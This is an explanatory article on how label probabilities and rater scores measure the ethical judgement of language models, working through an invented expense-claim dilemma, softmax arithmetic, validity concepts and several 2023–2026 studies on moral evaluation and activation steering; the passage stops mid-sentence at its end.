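# Label probabilities and rater scores as measures of ethical judgement in language models

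## What the two measures record and what makes a measure valid

Label probabilities and rater scores are two measures of ethical judgement in language models. A label probability is the probability a model assigns to a word that names an ethical theory, such as "utilitarianism", relative to the words for rival theories. A rater score is the number or category that a person, or a second language model, gives to the reasons a model has written in its own words. Researchers use these measures to describe the moral outlook expressed in a model's answers, to compare models, and to check whether an attempt to change that outlook has worked. The two measures can disagree, and nobody can independently check how utilitarian a model is, so choosing between them raises questions that psychologists have long asked about tests of personality and attitude.

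### One dilemma, measured twice

Suppose Dana learns that Tom, a friend at her firm, has claimed £200 in travel expenses for a trip he never took. Nobody else has noticed. Should she report him?

To obtain a label probability, a researcher gives a model the story and asks for a verdict and the ethical theory behind it, in an answer that contains a fixed phrase. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) used the phrase "From a" and measured the probability the model gave to "utilitarianism" and "deontology" as the next word. For Dana's case, the result might be 0.62 for utilitarianism. Whatever the model writes after the phrase does not affect this number.

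To obtain a rater score, the researcher asks the model what Dana should do and why, without offering any options. A rater follows instructions to score the paragraph the model writes, giving it, say, 2 out of 5 for its reliance on utilitarian reasons. Both figures are invented, but they show how the measures can disagree, since the label probability leans towards utilitarianism and the rater score does not.

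### Tokens, softmax and sampling

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long word such as "deontology" may take up several tokens, and Yuan and colleagues read the probability of the first. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give it in this form:

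$$P(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Here *s(w)* is the score of token *w*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses.

For example, a model with a vocabulary of only three words might follow "From a" with scores of 2.0 for "utilitarian", 1.5 for "deontological" and 0 for "practical". At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, which sum to 12.87, so the probabilities are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The label probability of "utilitarian" is its share of the total for the two framework labels, 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.35) = 0.62. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential, which sharpens the three-word distribution to 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

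The model writes text by computing these probabilities, drawing a token, adding it to the text and starting again, as slides from Stanford University describe. The resulting text depends on how the model draws each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the three-word model would write "utilitarian" every time. Pure sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "practical" would appear in about one in thirteen answers. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a set combined probability. If that is set at 90 per cent, "practical" is excluded because the two framework labels already cover 92 per cent.

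A researcher who saw only greedy answers would count ten "utilitarian" answers out of ten and miss the one-third probability that the model gave to "deontological". Reading the probabilities directly avoids this error. The method is general, and the Stanford slides use it to classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

### Two ethical theories

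According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, counting everyone's wellbeing equally. A utilitarian in Dana's place would compare how reporting and staying silent would each affect Tom, the firm, their colleagues and herself.

According to deontology, duties and rules make acts right or wrong, so an act can be wrong even when it would do more good than the alternative. A deontologist in Dana's place would ask what she owes to her employer and what she owes to her friend.

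Either theory could support reporting Tom or keeping quiet. A utilitarian might keep quiet because Tom would lose his job over a trifling sum, or report him because padded claims spread. A deontologist might report him out of honesty or keep quiet out of loyalty. An observer could not infer from Dana's decision alone which theory she held, and the same is true of a model's decision.

### Four things that studies call ethical judgement

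Studies use "ethical judgement" to mean at least four things: the verdict, the framework the model names, the reasons it writes, and the quality of those reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 68 evaluated verdicts, but only 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed how good the reasoning was.

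*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) breaks moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning those facts into moral considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. An answer to Dana can be utilitarian throughout and still do badly on these, for instance by dwelling on Tom's lost job and never mentioning the firm's loss. Scores for how utilitarian an answer is and how well reasoned it is therefore measure different constructs, the properties that a researcher wants a measure to capture.

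Two models might both tell Dana to report Tom, and both open with "From a deontological perspective". The first then says that Dana has accepted a position of trust and owes her employer the truth. The second says that silence would encourage further claims, that the losses would grow, and that Tom would end up in worse trouble later. The verdict and the label are the same, but the second model's reasons are about consequences, and its label probability would not show this.

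*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts and the grounds for them from human annotators and seven models on 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority human verdict in 88.9 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.7 per cent, but Gemini's grounds differed substantially more from the annotators' than Claude's did. In one case, a driver who is asked whether he shouldn't be paying cash at the toll booth replies that he can't be expected to, because he stole the car. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong.

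A single mismatch of this kind is weak evidence, because people disagree about grounds too. The annotators picked moral principles from a fixed list, and in the cases about duties, two annotators' choices overlapped only slightly more (0.265, where 1 means identical choices) than an annotator's and a model's did (0.235). The overall pattern is stronger evidence, and a comparison of verdicts would not have shown it. Across the duty cases, the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, 37.9 per cent of the time, whereas the three leading commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time.

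### Reliability

Reliability is how far repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) distinguishes three forms. Test–retest reliability concerns whether Dana's case yields 0.62 again tomorrow. Parallel-forms reliability concerns whether it still yields 0.62 after a change that should not matter, such as a new name for Tom or a different layout of the question. Internal consistency concerns whether several dilemmas aimed at the same construct, such as the travel claim, a padded invoice and a false sick day, give similar results.

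A retest is often too easy for language models. At temperature 0 a model picks the most probable token each time, so repetition gives near-perfect agreement, as Lin notes. Label probabilities are just as repeatable at any temperature setting, because the researcher reads them from the distribution instead of sampling. Parallel forms are a harder test. Lin describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the option names "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' moral preferences reversed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, describes one reason why such changes can matter. When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of reporting Tom?", the answer may have come from its moral verdict, the word "yes" itself, or the position of "yes" among the printed options.

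Rater scores have a further source of error, since two raters may read the same paragraph differently. Error makes a measure less reliable, and the observed correlation between a measure and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If the scores for answers to Dana's dilemma had a reliability of 0.40, they could correlate with a perfectly measured criterion at no more than about 0.63, however strong the true relationship.

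### Validity

A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. A model might consistently produce "utilitarian" after "From a" because the word is common there in its training text. Lin treats validity as an argument for a particular interpretation of a score, so the same 0.62 may be good evidence of which word comes next but poor evidence that the model prefers utilitarian reasons. Three kinds of evidence are common in that argument.

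*Convergent validity* is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. Across a hundred dilemmas like Dana's, raters should find more utilitarian reasons where the label probability is high. This agreement is evidence of validity only if the methods are different enough. Yuan and colleagues report that, on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has an average label probability of 62.5 per cent and a label rate (the share of written answers that name utilitarianism) of 60.9 per cent. The two figures are close, but the written answers are generated from the same distribution that the label probability is taken from, so a mere habit of using the word "utilitarianism" would raise both.

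*Discriminant validity* is low agreement between measures meant to capture different constructs. If the utilitarian score rose whenever a model told Dana to keep quiet, it would be measuring leniency. A rater score that rose with the length of the answer would have a similar fault.

*Criterion validity* is how well a score predicts something outside the test. Suppose the model is deployed to check the firm's expense claims and comes across Tom's. If a high utilitarian score means what it appears to mean, models with high scores should change their behaviour more than others when the consequences change but the duty stays the same, for example when a quiet word would be enough to get the money back. This prediction could easily fail. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that some chose actions that did not match their stated justifications.

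Measures can also be reliable without converging. Nunes and colleagues (2024), whose results appear in MINT Research Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two instruments built on the same psychological theory, one about abstract values and one about concrete cases. Within each instrument, the models answered about as consistently as people do. But their answers on one instrument explained only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in their answers on the other, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people. Both models are now old, and the human figures are also modest, but a researcher who had used only one instrument would not have detected the mismatch.

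### Why there is no answer key

The simplest way to validate a measure is to compare it with the truth, and many studies try to do this for verdicts. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 52 of the 69 papers compared models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the majority view of paid annotators. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on most moral questions above a certain level of complexity. Different methods of combining their views into one answer give different results, and the combined answer may be inconsistent. Machidon and colleagues accept this point for their own data and treat the majority verdict as a convenient comparison, not as moral truth.

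That objection concerns whether Dana ought to report Tom. How utilitarian an answer is looks like a descriptive question, and moral disagreement alone would not prevent it from having a correct answer, since people who reject Jeremy Bentham's ethics can still agree that he was a utilitarian. But there is no unit for measuring how utilitarian a piece of moral prose is, and the prose often fits both theories. One competent rater may read "If everyone padded their expenses, the firm could trust nobody's claims" as a forecast of bad consequences, while another may read it as the deontological test of whether a person could want everyone to follow the same rule. Yuan and colleagues argue against raters partly because even human annotators struggle to say *how* utilitarian or *how* deontological a response is. Using a label probability removes the raters' uncertainty but does not supply a standard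 for measuring this. A figure of 0.62 is exact as a share of probability, but reading it as "62 per cent utilitarian" is an interpretation.

A deeper doubt is whether the construct exists in the model at all. Lin cites a strict account of validity, under which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. We cannot assume that a language model has a standing preference for utilitarian reasons that meets these conditions.

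Either measure therefore needs several kinds of evidence together, and Lin takes five from the standards for psychological testing. In Dana's case, researchers would need to examine whether one story about expenses represents moral life well enough (content), what process inside the model produced the label or the reasons (response processes), and whether answers to related dilemmas correlate as the theory predicts (internal structure). They would also need to examine whether the score relates to other measures and to behaviour as it should (relations to other variables), and what follows if people act on it (consequences). The evidence required also depends on the model's role. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026), Lin requires all five kinds when the model is itself the object of study. When a model only codes text for researchers,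 less evidence is needed, chiefly that the model agrees with human coders or another accepted standard. A study in which one language model scores another's answer to Dana's dilemma therefore needs all five kinds for the model that answers and evidence of agreement for the model that scores.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions about what to measure. Yuan and colleagues use the label probability because it is continuous and needs no rater. Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to score the reasoning, because a model should be able to justify its verdict where reasonable people disagree. Huang presents the same dilemma in many equivalent forms and compares the answers, because the answer to any single form reflects both the model's judgement and the effects of that form.

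## The case for reading the probability of a framework label

Yuan and colleagues' method lets a user set how far a language model should reason from utilitarianism and how far from deontology, say 70 per cent and 30 per cent. They needed a measure to check whether a model set to 70 per cent utilitarianism ended up near 70. Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to score answers, but Yuan and colleagues doubt that any rater can score prose this finely. A reader can often tell that an answer to Dana's dilemma relies on consequences, but not whether it is 60 or 70 per cent utilitarian. The label probability gives one number for each dilemma, on the same scale as the user's setting, and anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt should get the same number.

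A probability can also show changes that a single answer does not. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) estimated how likely 22 models were to break a moral rule in a dilemma. They then added a detail, such as the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, or a family tie to the people at risk. Most of the shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. A model that moves from 20 to 30 per cent is still more likely to keep the rule than break it, so a researcher who looked only at the most probable verdict would record no change. Sauter and Schirmer measured choices of action, but the same holds for framework labels. If a new detail moved Dana's case from 0.62 to 0.74, "utilitarian" would be the more probable label both times.

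### From opinion polls to ethical labels

Yuan and colleagues took their way of reading probabilities from a study of public opinion. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. After each question they read the log probability of each option letter, converted it to a probability and divided it by the total for all the option letters, ignoring any other continuation. If the only options were A and B, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, the model's opinion would be 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B. They left the option of refusing to answer out of this calculation and measured its share separately.

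The division made sense for opinion polls because the questions have no correct answer, and a population's answers to each one form a distribution. Santurkar and colleagues could compare a model's 75 per cent with the percentage of Americans, or of Democrats, who chose A. Yuan and colleagues kept the division but had no human distribution to compare the result with.

A model's probabilities provide little more information than a single answer when they are extreme. In the opinion study, for example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model trained with human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent.

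Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, turned from opinions to moral choices. They gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions, and defined the *action likelihood* of an action as the total probability of every text that expresses a choice of it:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the scenario, *a* is the action, and *c(a)* is the set of texts that mean "I choose *a*". In Dana's case, "Report him", "I would tell the firm" and the letter of the matching option all count as reporting. Because models react to the form of a question, Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario in six forms, using three templates, each with the two actions in both orders, and averaged the results. If the likelihoods of reporting across the six forms were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average would be 0.6.

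The label probability is narrower than the action likelihood because it counts only one token for each framework, and Yuan and colleagues put the question in only one form. A sentence that began "From a consequentialist perspective" would add nothing to the utilitarian total. The label probability also concerns which framework a model names, whereas the action likelihood concerns what the model would do.

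### The prompt and the formula

The 495 test dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o mini shortened the stories. The prompt then asks for two things in a fixed order. The model first gives a verdict on the narrator's behaviour, "Morally Acceptable" or "Morally Unacceptable". It then gives its reason in one sentence, which must state the main framework it relies on, deontology or utilitarianism, and must begin "From a [framework] perspective". Yuan and colleagues read the probabilities right after the words "From a", taking *p*<sub>uti</sub> from the first token of "utilitarianism" and *p*<sub>deo</sub> from the first token of "deontology". The label probability is

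$$U = \frac{p_{\text{uti}}}{p_{\text{uti}} + p_{\text{deo}}}$$

Both probabilities come from the same softmax, so the scores of all the other tokens cancel out. The result depends only on the difference between the scores of the two labels:

$$U = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{uti}} - s_{\text{deo}})/T}}$$

The model with a three-word vocabulary gave the labels scores of 2.0 and 1.5. That difference of 0.5 yields 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 0.5. Researchers therefore need to state the temperature at which they read a label probability, and they can compare two models only at the same temperature.

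Reading only the first token can also cause errors. If a tokenizer splits "deontology" into "de" and a remainder, *p*<sub>deo</sub> includes the probability of every other word that starts with "de". The error should be small here because the prompt offers only two frameworks.

Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, used the same kind of difference without converting it into a share. They gave models prompts such as "In India, homosexuality is", subtracted the log probability of "unethical" from that of "ethical", and averaged the result over five pairs of opposed terms. They compared the scores with two international surveys of moral attitudes. GPT-2's scores were almost unrelated to the survey answers, and even the best model, a version of BLOOM, showed only some positive correlations. An exact score can therefore fail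 to match what people think, though all of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Yuan and colleagues read the label probability after the model has written its verdict, so the verdict affects that probability. Suppose the prompt asks whether Dana acted acceptably in keeping quiet. After "Morally Acceptable" the label probability might be 0.90, because the model defends her silence by pointing to the small sum involved. After "Morally Unacceptable" it might be 0.40. If the model calls her silence acceptable 44 per cent of the time, the average is 0.44 × 0.90 + 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.62, although any single reading would be either 0.90 or 0.40. Two models could therefore differ in their label probabilities only because they reach different verdicts. The measure shows which framework a model names to support a verdict it has already given,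 but it cannot show that the framework led to the verdict.

### Label probability and label rate

Yuan and colleagues compare the average label probability with the label rate, found by counting the written answers that name only utilitarianism. The results for the three models in their normal state over the 495 dilemmas were as follows.

| Model | Label probability (%) | Label rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
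| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 80.9 | 81.9 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58.1 | 59.4 |

The two columns never differ by more than 1.6 points, and Yuan and colleagues call the differences negligible. This agreement is not evidence of convergent validity, because both figures come from the same distribution and sampling alone would make them agree. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, it answers "utilitarianism" with probability *U*, so the expected label rate is the average of *U*. The standard error of the label rate over 495 answers is at most 2.2 points, so all three differences could be due to chance.

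Agreement would be less automatic under greedy decoding, because the label rate would then be the share of dilemmas in which *U* is above 0.5. Close agreement would suggest that most of the individual probabilities were near 0 or 1. Yuan and colleagues say that they used sampling in a later variant of the experiment, but not how the models chose tokens in this comparison.

The agreement does show that Yuan and colleagues read the probabilities in the right place. Probabilities read at the start of a response can be misleading. The full title of *My Answer is C* (2024) states that first-token probabilities do not match text answers in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. The study used the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. A mismatch can arise when a model asked for an option letter begins with "Sure" or a refusal, because the probabilities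 of "A" and "B" as the first token then describe an answer the model was not about to give. Reading after "From a" avoids this problem, because the label comes next.

### How much probability the two labels hold

Dividing by the two labels' combined probability hides how large that combined probability is. If "utilitarianism" has a probability of 0.60 and "deontology" 0.20, the label probability for "utilitarianism" is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the two probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, although the model would then continue with some other word 96 per cent of the time.

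The total probability of the measured words depends heavily on the prompt. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, gave models short phrases to complete, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is", and added up the probabilities of 28 evaluative words, including "good", "right", "bad" and "wrong". In a preliminary test with the small model Llama-3.2-1B, these words accounted for between 2 and 16 per cent of the probability. The share rose to between 31 and 63 per cent when the prompt began with two example sentences that contained no moral information, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad.

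Comparing the probabilities of evaluative words can show the direction of a model's preference even when those words have a small total probability. Liga and colleagues also tested 14 models without the examples, on pairs of phrases that differed in a word or two, such as comforting the child and mocking the child. The evaluative words received only 2 to 3 per cent of the probability, but the models still favoured the positive words for the better phrase in 94 to 97 per cent of the pairs.

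The apparent strength of the preference depends on the calculation. The usual score in that study subtracts the total probability of the negative words from that of the positive words. This gives 0.40 for the first example above and 0.02 for the second, so it reflects how much probability the words hold, which division removes. When the evaluative words held little probability, Liga and colleagues switched to a log ratio, which is the same for both examples. A study of framework labels could report the sum *p*<sub>uti</sub> + *p*<sub>deo</sub> next to *U* to show how much probability the two labels held.

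The objection probably matters little for the prompt that Yuan and colleagues used. They count an answer as non-compliant if it does not begin with the required phrase or if it analyses the case under both frameworks. When they steered the models fully towards one framework, only 1.0 to 1.4 per cent of LLaMA-2's answers were non-compliant. If the model sampled its answers, the two labels must have held nearly all of the probability after "From a". The non-compliance rate was 5 to 6 per cent for Vicuna and 11 to 15 per cent for Yi-1.5, so it is less safe to assume this for Yi-1.5.

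The study by Liga and colleagues also provides some of the best evidence for reading labels. They asked the 14 models to complete phrases with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words for five standards: morality, prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Five people had already rated which standard each phrase involved, without seeing any model output. The most probable standard matched the one people had chosen in 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is a kind of convergent validity that the label rate cannot provide, because the human ratings did not come from the models' probabilities. But the task was easier than identifying a framework. Liga and colleagues kept only phrases on which at least four of the five people agreed, and deciding whether a case is about morals or manners is simpler than deciding whether an argument about Dana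 is utilitarian or deontological.

### One axis for two theories

The two label probabilities add up to one, so they can be the same for a text that is strong on both theories and a text that is weak on both. Suppose one model answers Dana's dilemma by arguing in detail both that padded claims would spread and that she owes her employer the truth. Another says only that reporting a friend would be awkward. A rater with a separate five-point scale for each theory could give the first answer 5 on both scales and the second answer 1 on both. But if each model assigned the two labels equal probability, both answers would have a label probability of 0.50.

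The prompt asks for one main framework, and Yuan and colleagues discard answers that discuss both frameworks. Everyday moral arguments often combine the two, so the remaining answers may be tidier than what the model would write without that instruction.

The figure also depends on which other labels the prompt offers. When Yuan and colleagues replaced deontology with justice, LLaMA-2's label probability for utilitarianism was 62.1 per cent, almost the same as the 62.5 per cent it had against deontology. If a prompt offered all three labels and these ratios stayed the same, utilitarianism would have about 45 per cent, justice 28 and deontology 27, so utilitarianism would lose the majority it had against each rival alone. This is only a rough illustration, since it combines averages from two different prompts.

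The choice of dilemmas makes an even larger difference. On DailyDilemmas, a separate collection of everyday cases, the unsteered LLaMA-2 gave the utilitarian label an average probability of 42.7 per cent, so "deontology" was the more probable label. The 62.5 per cent figure therefore describes the model's answers to one set of stories from one forum, and it would be an overstatement to call the model 62.5 per cent utilitarian.

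Yuan and colleagues reply that they want to control a single axis. They treat utilitarianism and deontology as two ends of a spectrum and let the user choose a point on it, without claiming that real systems must choose between the two theories. They name virtue ethics and care ethics as extensions that would need a different design. The reply is a good one when the aim is control, since a user who asks for more of one theory is also asking for less of the other. It does not help a researcher who wants to describe a model's moral outlook. That researcher needs a separate measure for each theory, so that both scores can be high or low together.

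### Steering towards a label

The most impressive results for the label probability come from the steering experiment, in which Yuan and colleagues changed the models' internal activity while the models generated text. They first identified attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the current position, whose activity predicted human labels in both the deontology and utilitarianism parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. They then looked for units in the next stage of the network that were associated with each framework label. To steer a model fully towards utilitarianism, they blocked the signals from the selected heads to the units associated only with deontology.

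For the settings in between, they recorded the models' internal states under each kind of blocking and extracted a direction for each of the two frameworks. At every token, they shifted the state by the smallest amount that made the two directions match the user's weights. The table gives the average label probabilities, in per cent, without steering and with full steering towards either framework.

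| Model | Unsteered | Towards utilitarianism | Towards deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 62.5 | 83.5 | 19.6 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 80.9 | 61.0 | 15.5 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58.1 | 89.1 | 15.8 |

With the finer control, LLaMA-2 stayed within five points of all eleven targets from 0 to 100 per cent. Writing the weights into the prompt worked much worse. At a weight of 70 per cent for utilitarianism, the average was about 91 per cent, and at a weight of 40 it was about 10, so the instruction acted almost like a switch. Because these figures are averages, a result of 70 per cent could mean that every dilemma had a label probability of 0.70, or that the model was almost certain of utilitarianism in 70 per cent of the dilemmas and of deontology in the rest. Yuan and colleagues report that many individual values were close to 1 at the higher settings, so part of the apparent gradation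 came from averaging nearly certain answers.

The experiment is also partly circular because of how Yuan and colleagues chose the units. A language model stores a list of output weights for every token, and the token's score is high when the model's internal state matches those weights. Yuan and colleagues took the output weights for the first token of "utilitarianism" and chose the units whose input weights pointed in a similar direction, then did the same for "deontology". They judged the steering by the probability of those same two tokens. These probabilities would move even if the chosen units affected only which word the model wrote after "From a" and not its reasons. The directions for the finer control have a similar weakness, because Yuan and colleagues averaged the internal states over the whole written answer, including the label.

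Steering may change the label a model gives without a matching change in its judgement. Liga and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between moral phrases and phrases about other matters, such as prudence or manners. Adding this direction to the internal state made all 14 models more likely to call a phrase a matter of morality. But when the models had to say whether the act was good or bad, the same direction lowered every kind of evaluation, not only the moral ones.

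Still, the test is not entirely circular, because the steering sometimes failed. Full steering towards utilitarianism reduced Vicuna's label probability from 80.9 to 61.0 per cent, which is the wrong direction, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as a milder response. When they extracted the directions with another statistical method, LLaMA-2's label probability averaged 85 per cent at a target of 0. They also asked people whether the sentence after the label fitted it, and this evidence does not depend on the label's probability.

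They also reply with a variant that removes the names of the theories. The model must choose which of two principles should take priority in general, answering with one letter. Option A is never to violate individual rights or duties, whatever the outcome, and option B is to maximise overall welfare, even if this sometimes means violating a right. At steering targets of 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent, the probability of B in LLaMA-2 was 86.7, 60.4, 34.9 and 15.9 per cent. It was 100 per cent at a target of 90 and 0 per cent at a target of 10, so control was coarser near the ends.

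This answers much of the objection. Neither "utilitarianism" nor "deontology" appears in the prompt or the answer, so the steering must affect more than the choice between those two words. A fixed preference for the letter B would not explain the result, because the probability of B rises and falls with the target. But the variant covers only one model, and the prompt as printed contains no dilemma, so the 495 runs repeat a single abstract question. Option A also mentions duties and option B mentions welfare, and the steering may have strengthened the association with such words. A more demanding test would describe two courses of action in Dana's case without any theoretical vocabulary and check whether the model's choice follows the setting.

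### Models that reason first and providers that withhold probabilities

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers complicates the measure in the same way as the verdict does, but to a much greater extent. By the time it reaches "From a", it may have written several hundred words about Dana's duties or about the effects on the firm, and these words largely settle which label comes next. The label probability then belongs to one piece of reasoning. To obtain a figure for the dilemma, a researcher has to let the model reason several times, read the label probability each time and take the average:

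$$\bar{U} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k$$

Here *K* is the number of pieces of reasoning and *U<sub>k</sub>* is the label probability after the *k*th. Five attempts at Dana's dilemma might give 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.13 and 0.03. The average is 0.62, but the next five attempts could easily average 0.40 or 0.80. The measure now has sampling error, and avoiding that was one of the reasons to use it. If the reasoning always settles the label, every *U<sub>k</sub>* is 0 or 1, and reading the probabilities is no more informative than counting the labels. Sauter and Schirmer switched off explicit reasoning in the models that offer it, and found only marginal differences when they switched it on. They measured which action the models chose, so reasoning may affect the naming of a framework differently.

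Some providers do not return token probabilities. In 2023, the interfaces to Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4 did not return them, and Scherrer and colleagues estimated the action likelihood by asking repeatedly and counting the answers. Sauter and Schirmer did this for all 22 of their models in 2026, which let them treat open and closed models alike. Providers can change what they return, so researchers studying a commercial model need to record what was available at the time. A researcher can run an open-weight model independently and read every probability.

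Counting is a workable substitute, but it takes many answers. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d* with 95 per cent confidence, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent answers. For a share of 0.6 and a margin of five points, this comes to 369. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers for each scenario, which gives a margin of about 12 points for a single case. An average over many dilemmas is much cheaper, because the errors in the individual cases largely cancel out. One answer to each of 495 dilemmas would estimate an average of 0.6 to within about four points. A researcher without access to probabilities can therefore still compare models at moderate cost, and loses mainly the ability to read a precise figure for a case such as Dana's.

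The three models in the study by Yuan and colleagues date from 2023 and 2024, have six or seven billion parameters, and do not reason at length before answering. Larger and newer models may give less varied probabilities. Sauter and Schirmer found that most providers' newer models kept to moral rules more firmly than their older ones, whereas Scherrer and colleagues had found many models close to undecided on the same kind of dilemma. If newer models choose labels in an equally one-sided way, many label probabilities will be close to 0 or 1, and a continuous measure will often add little to the label itself.

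## The case for scoring the reasoning a model writes

People who use a language model read its text and rarely see its token probabilities. If Dana asks a chatbot what to do about Tom, she gets a paragraph of advice. She can check the reasons in it, reject them or repeat them to her manager, but a label probability does not measure those reasons.

Free text also allows answers that a fixed format, such as the prompt by Yuan and colleagues, excludes. A model could advise Dana to speak to Tom first and report him only if he keeps the money. It could mention both her duty to the firm and the risk to Tom's job, or appeal to something that fits neither theory well, such as what a good friend would do. A drawback of the method is that someone then has to work out which verdict the answer gives.

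### Reasons where people disagree

Snoswell and colleagues argue for scoring a model's reasoning because moral questions have no answer key. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, they argue that people in a diverse society expect each other to be reasonable, not to hold one particular set of moral views. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes.

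Suppose one model tells Dana to report Tom and another tells her to talk to him first. Both verdicts fall within the acceptable range, so an evaluator would have to look at the other three points. These include whether the advice would change if Dana disliked Tom, and whether a model that overestimates the risk of Tom losing his job has made an understandable error. A label probability could help to test consistency, but an evaluator has to read the reasons to decide whether they are adequate.

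Snoswell and colleagues value reasons mainly because reasons help people cooperate. If a model tells Dana that £200 is too little to report, she can expect the same advice about another colleague's £200, and she can object if the advice differs. The researchers add that people show respect by justifying themselves to those who disagree with them. Developers could also use good examples of moral reasoning to train a model that recognises such reasoning, and that model could help train others.

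This argument requires a justification to be of good quality and to state the considerations that the verdict rests on. None of the 69 papers in the survey tested whether a model's verdict was based on the justification it gave. The papers that assessed quality often used simple checks for consistency and invented facts, or relied on people's subjective impressions. Snoswell and colleagues would instead divide a justification into steps and compare the model with human experts at each step, under several moral theories. Their argument therefore supports scoring reasons in principle, but it does not show that existing rater scores are valid.

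Snoswell and colleagues also object to the dilemmas themselves. Dana's story already picks out the facts that matter, which they compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model. A harder test would be to hide Tom's claim among a month of expense records and see whether the model notices it. This objection applies equally to label probabilities and rater scores.

### The same verdict on different grounds

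Machidon and colleagues compared verdicts and grounds on 100 items from each of the five parts of ETHICS: commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They selected short, clear items that seemed to require moral judgement, because many of the original items can be solved from factual knowledge or clues in the wording. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item.

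Annotators and models followed the same instructions. For the commonsense items, they decided whether an act was wrong and, if so, chose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. For the deontology items, they decided whether an excuse for not doing a duty was reasonable and then classified it, for example as irrelevant or morally wrong. For the justice items, they decided whether an expectation was reasonable and whether the person deserved what they expected.

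When annotators and models could choose several principles, Machidon and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of principles two sets shared by the number that appeared in either. If an annotator chose harm and promise-keeping and a model chose harm and respect, the overlap would be one third. For single choices, they used the share of pairs that agreed.

| Grounds | Two annotators | Annotator and model | Two leading commercial models |
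|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in commonsense items (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles in deontology items (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Type of excuse in deontology items (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason in justice items (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The leading models agree with the majority verdict more than 88 per cent of the time and with annotators' principles far less often, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because a majority is easier to match than an individual, and ten principles leave more room for disagreement than two labels. The annotators themselves agreed on 88.1 per cent of final labels but overlapped much less on principles. The first two columns give a fairer comparison. There, the models fall short of the annotators' agreement with each other by between 0.03 and 0.10, though the second column also includes four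 weaker open models.

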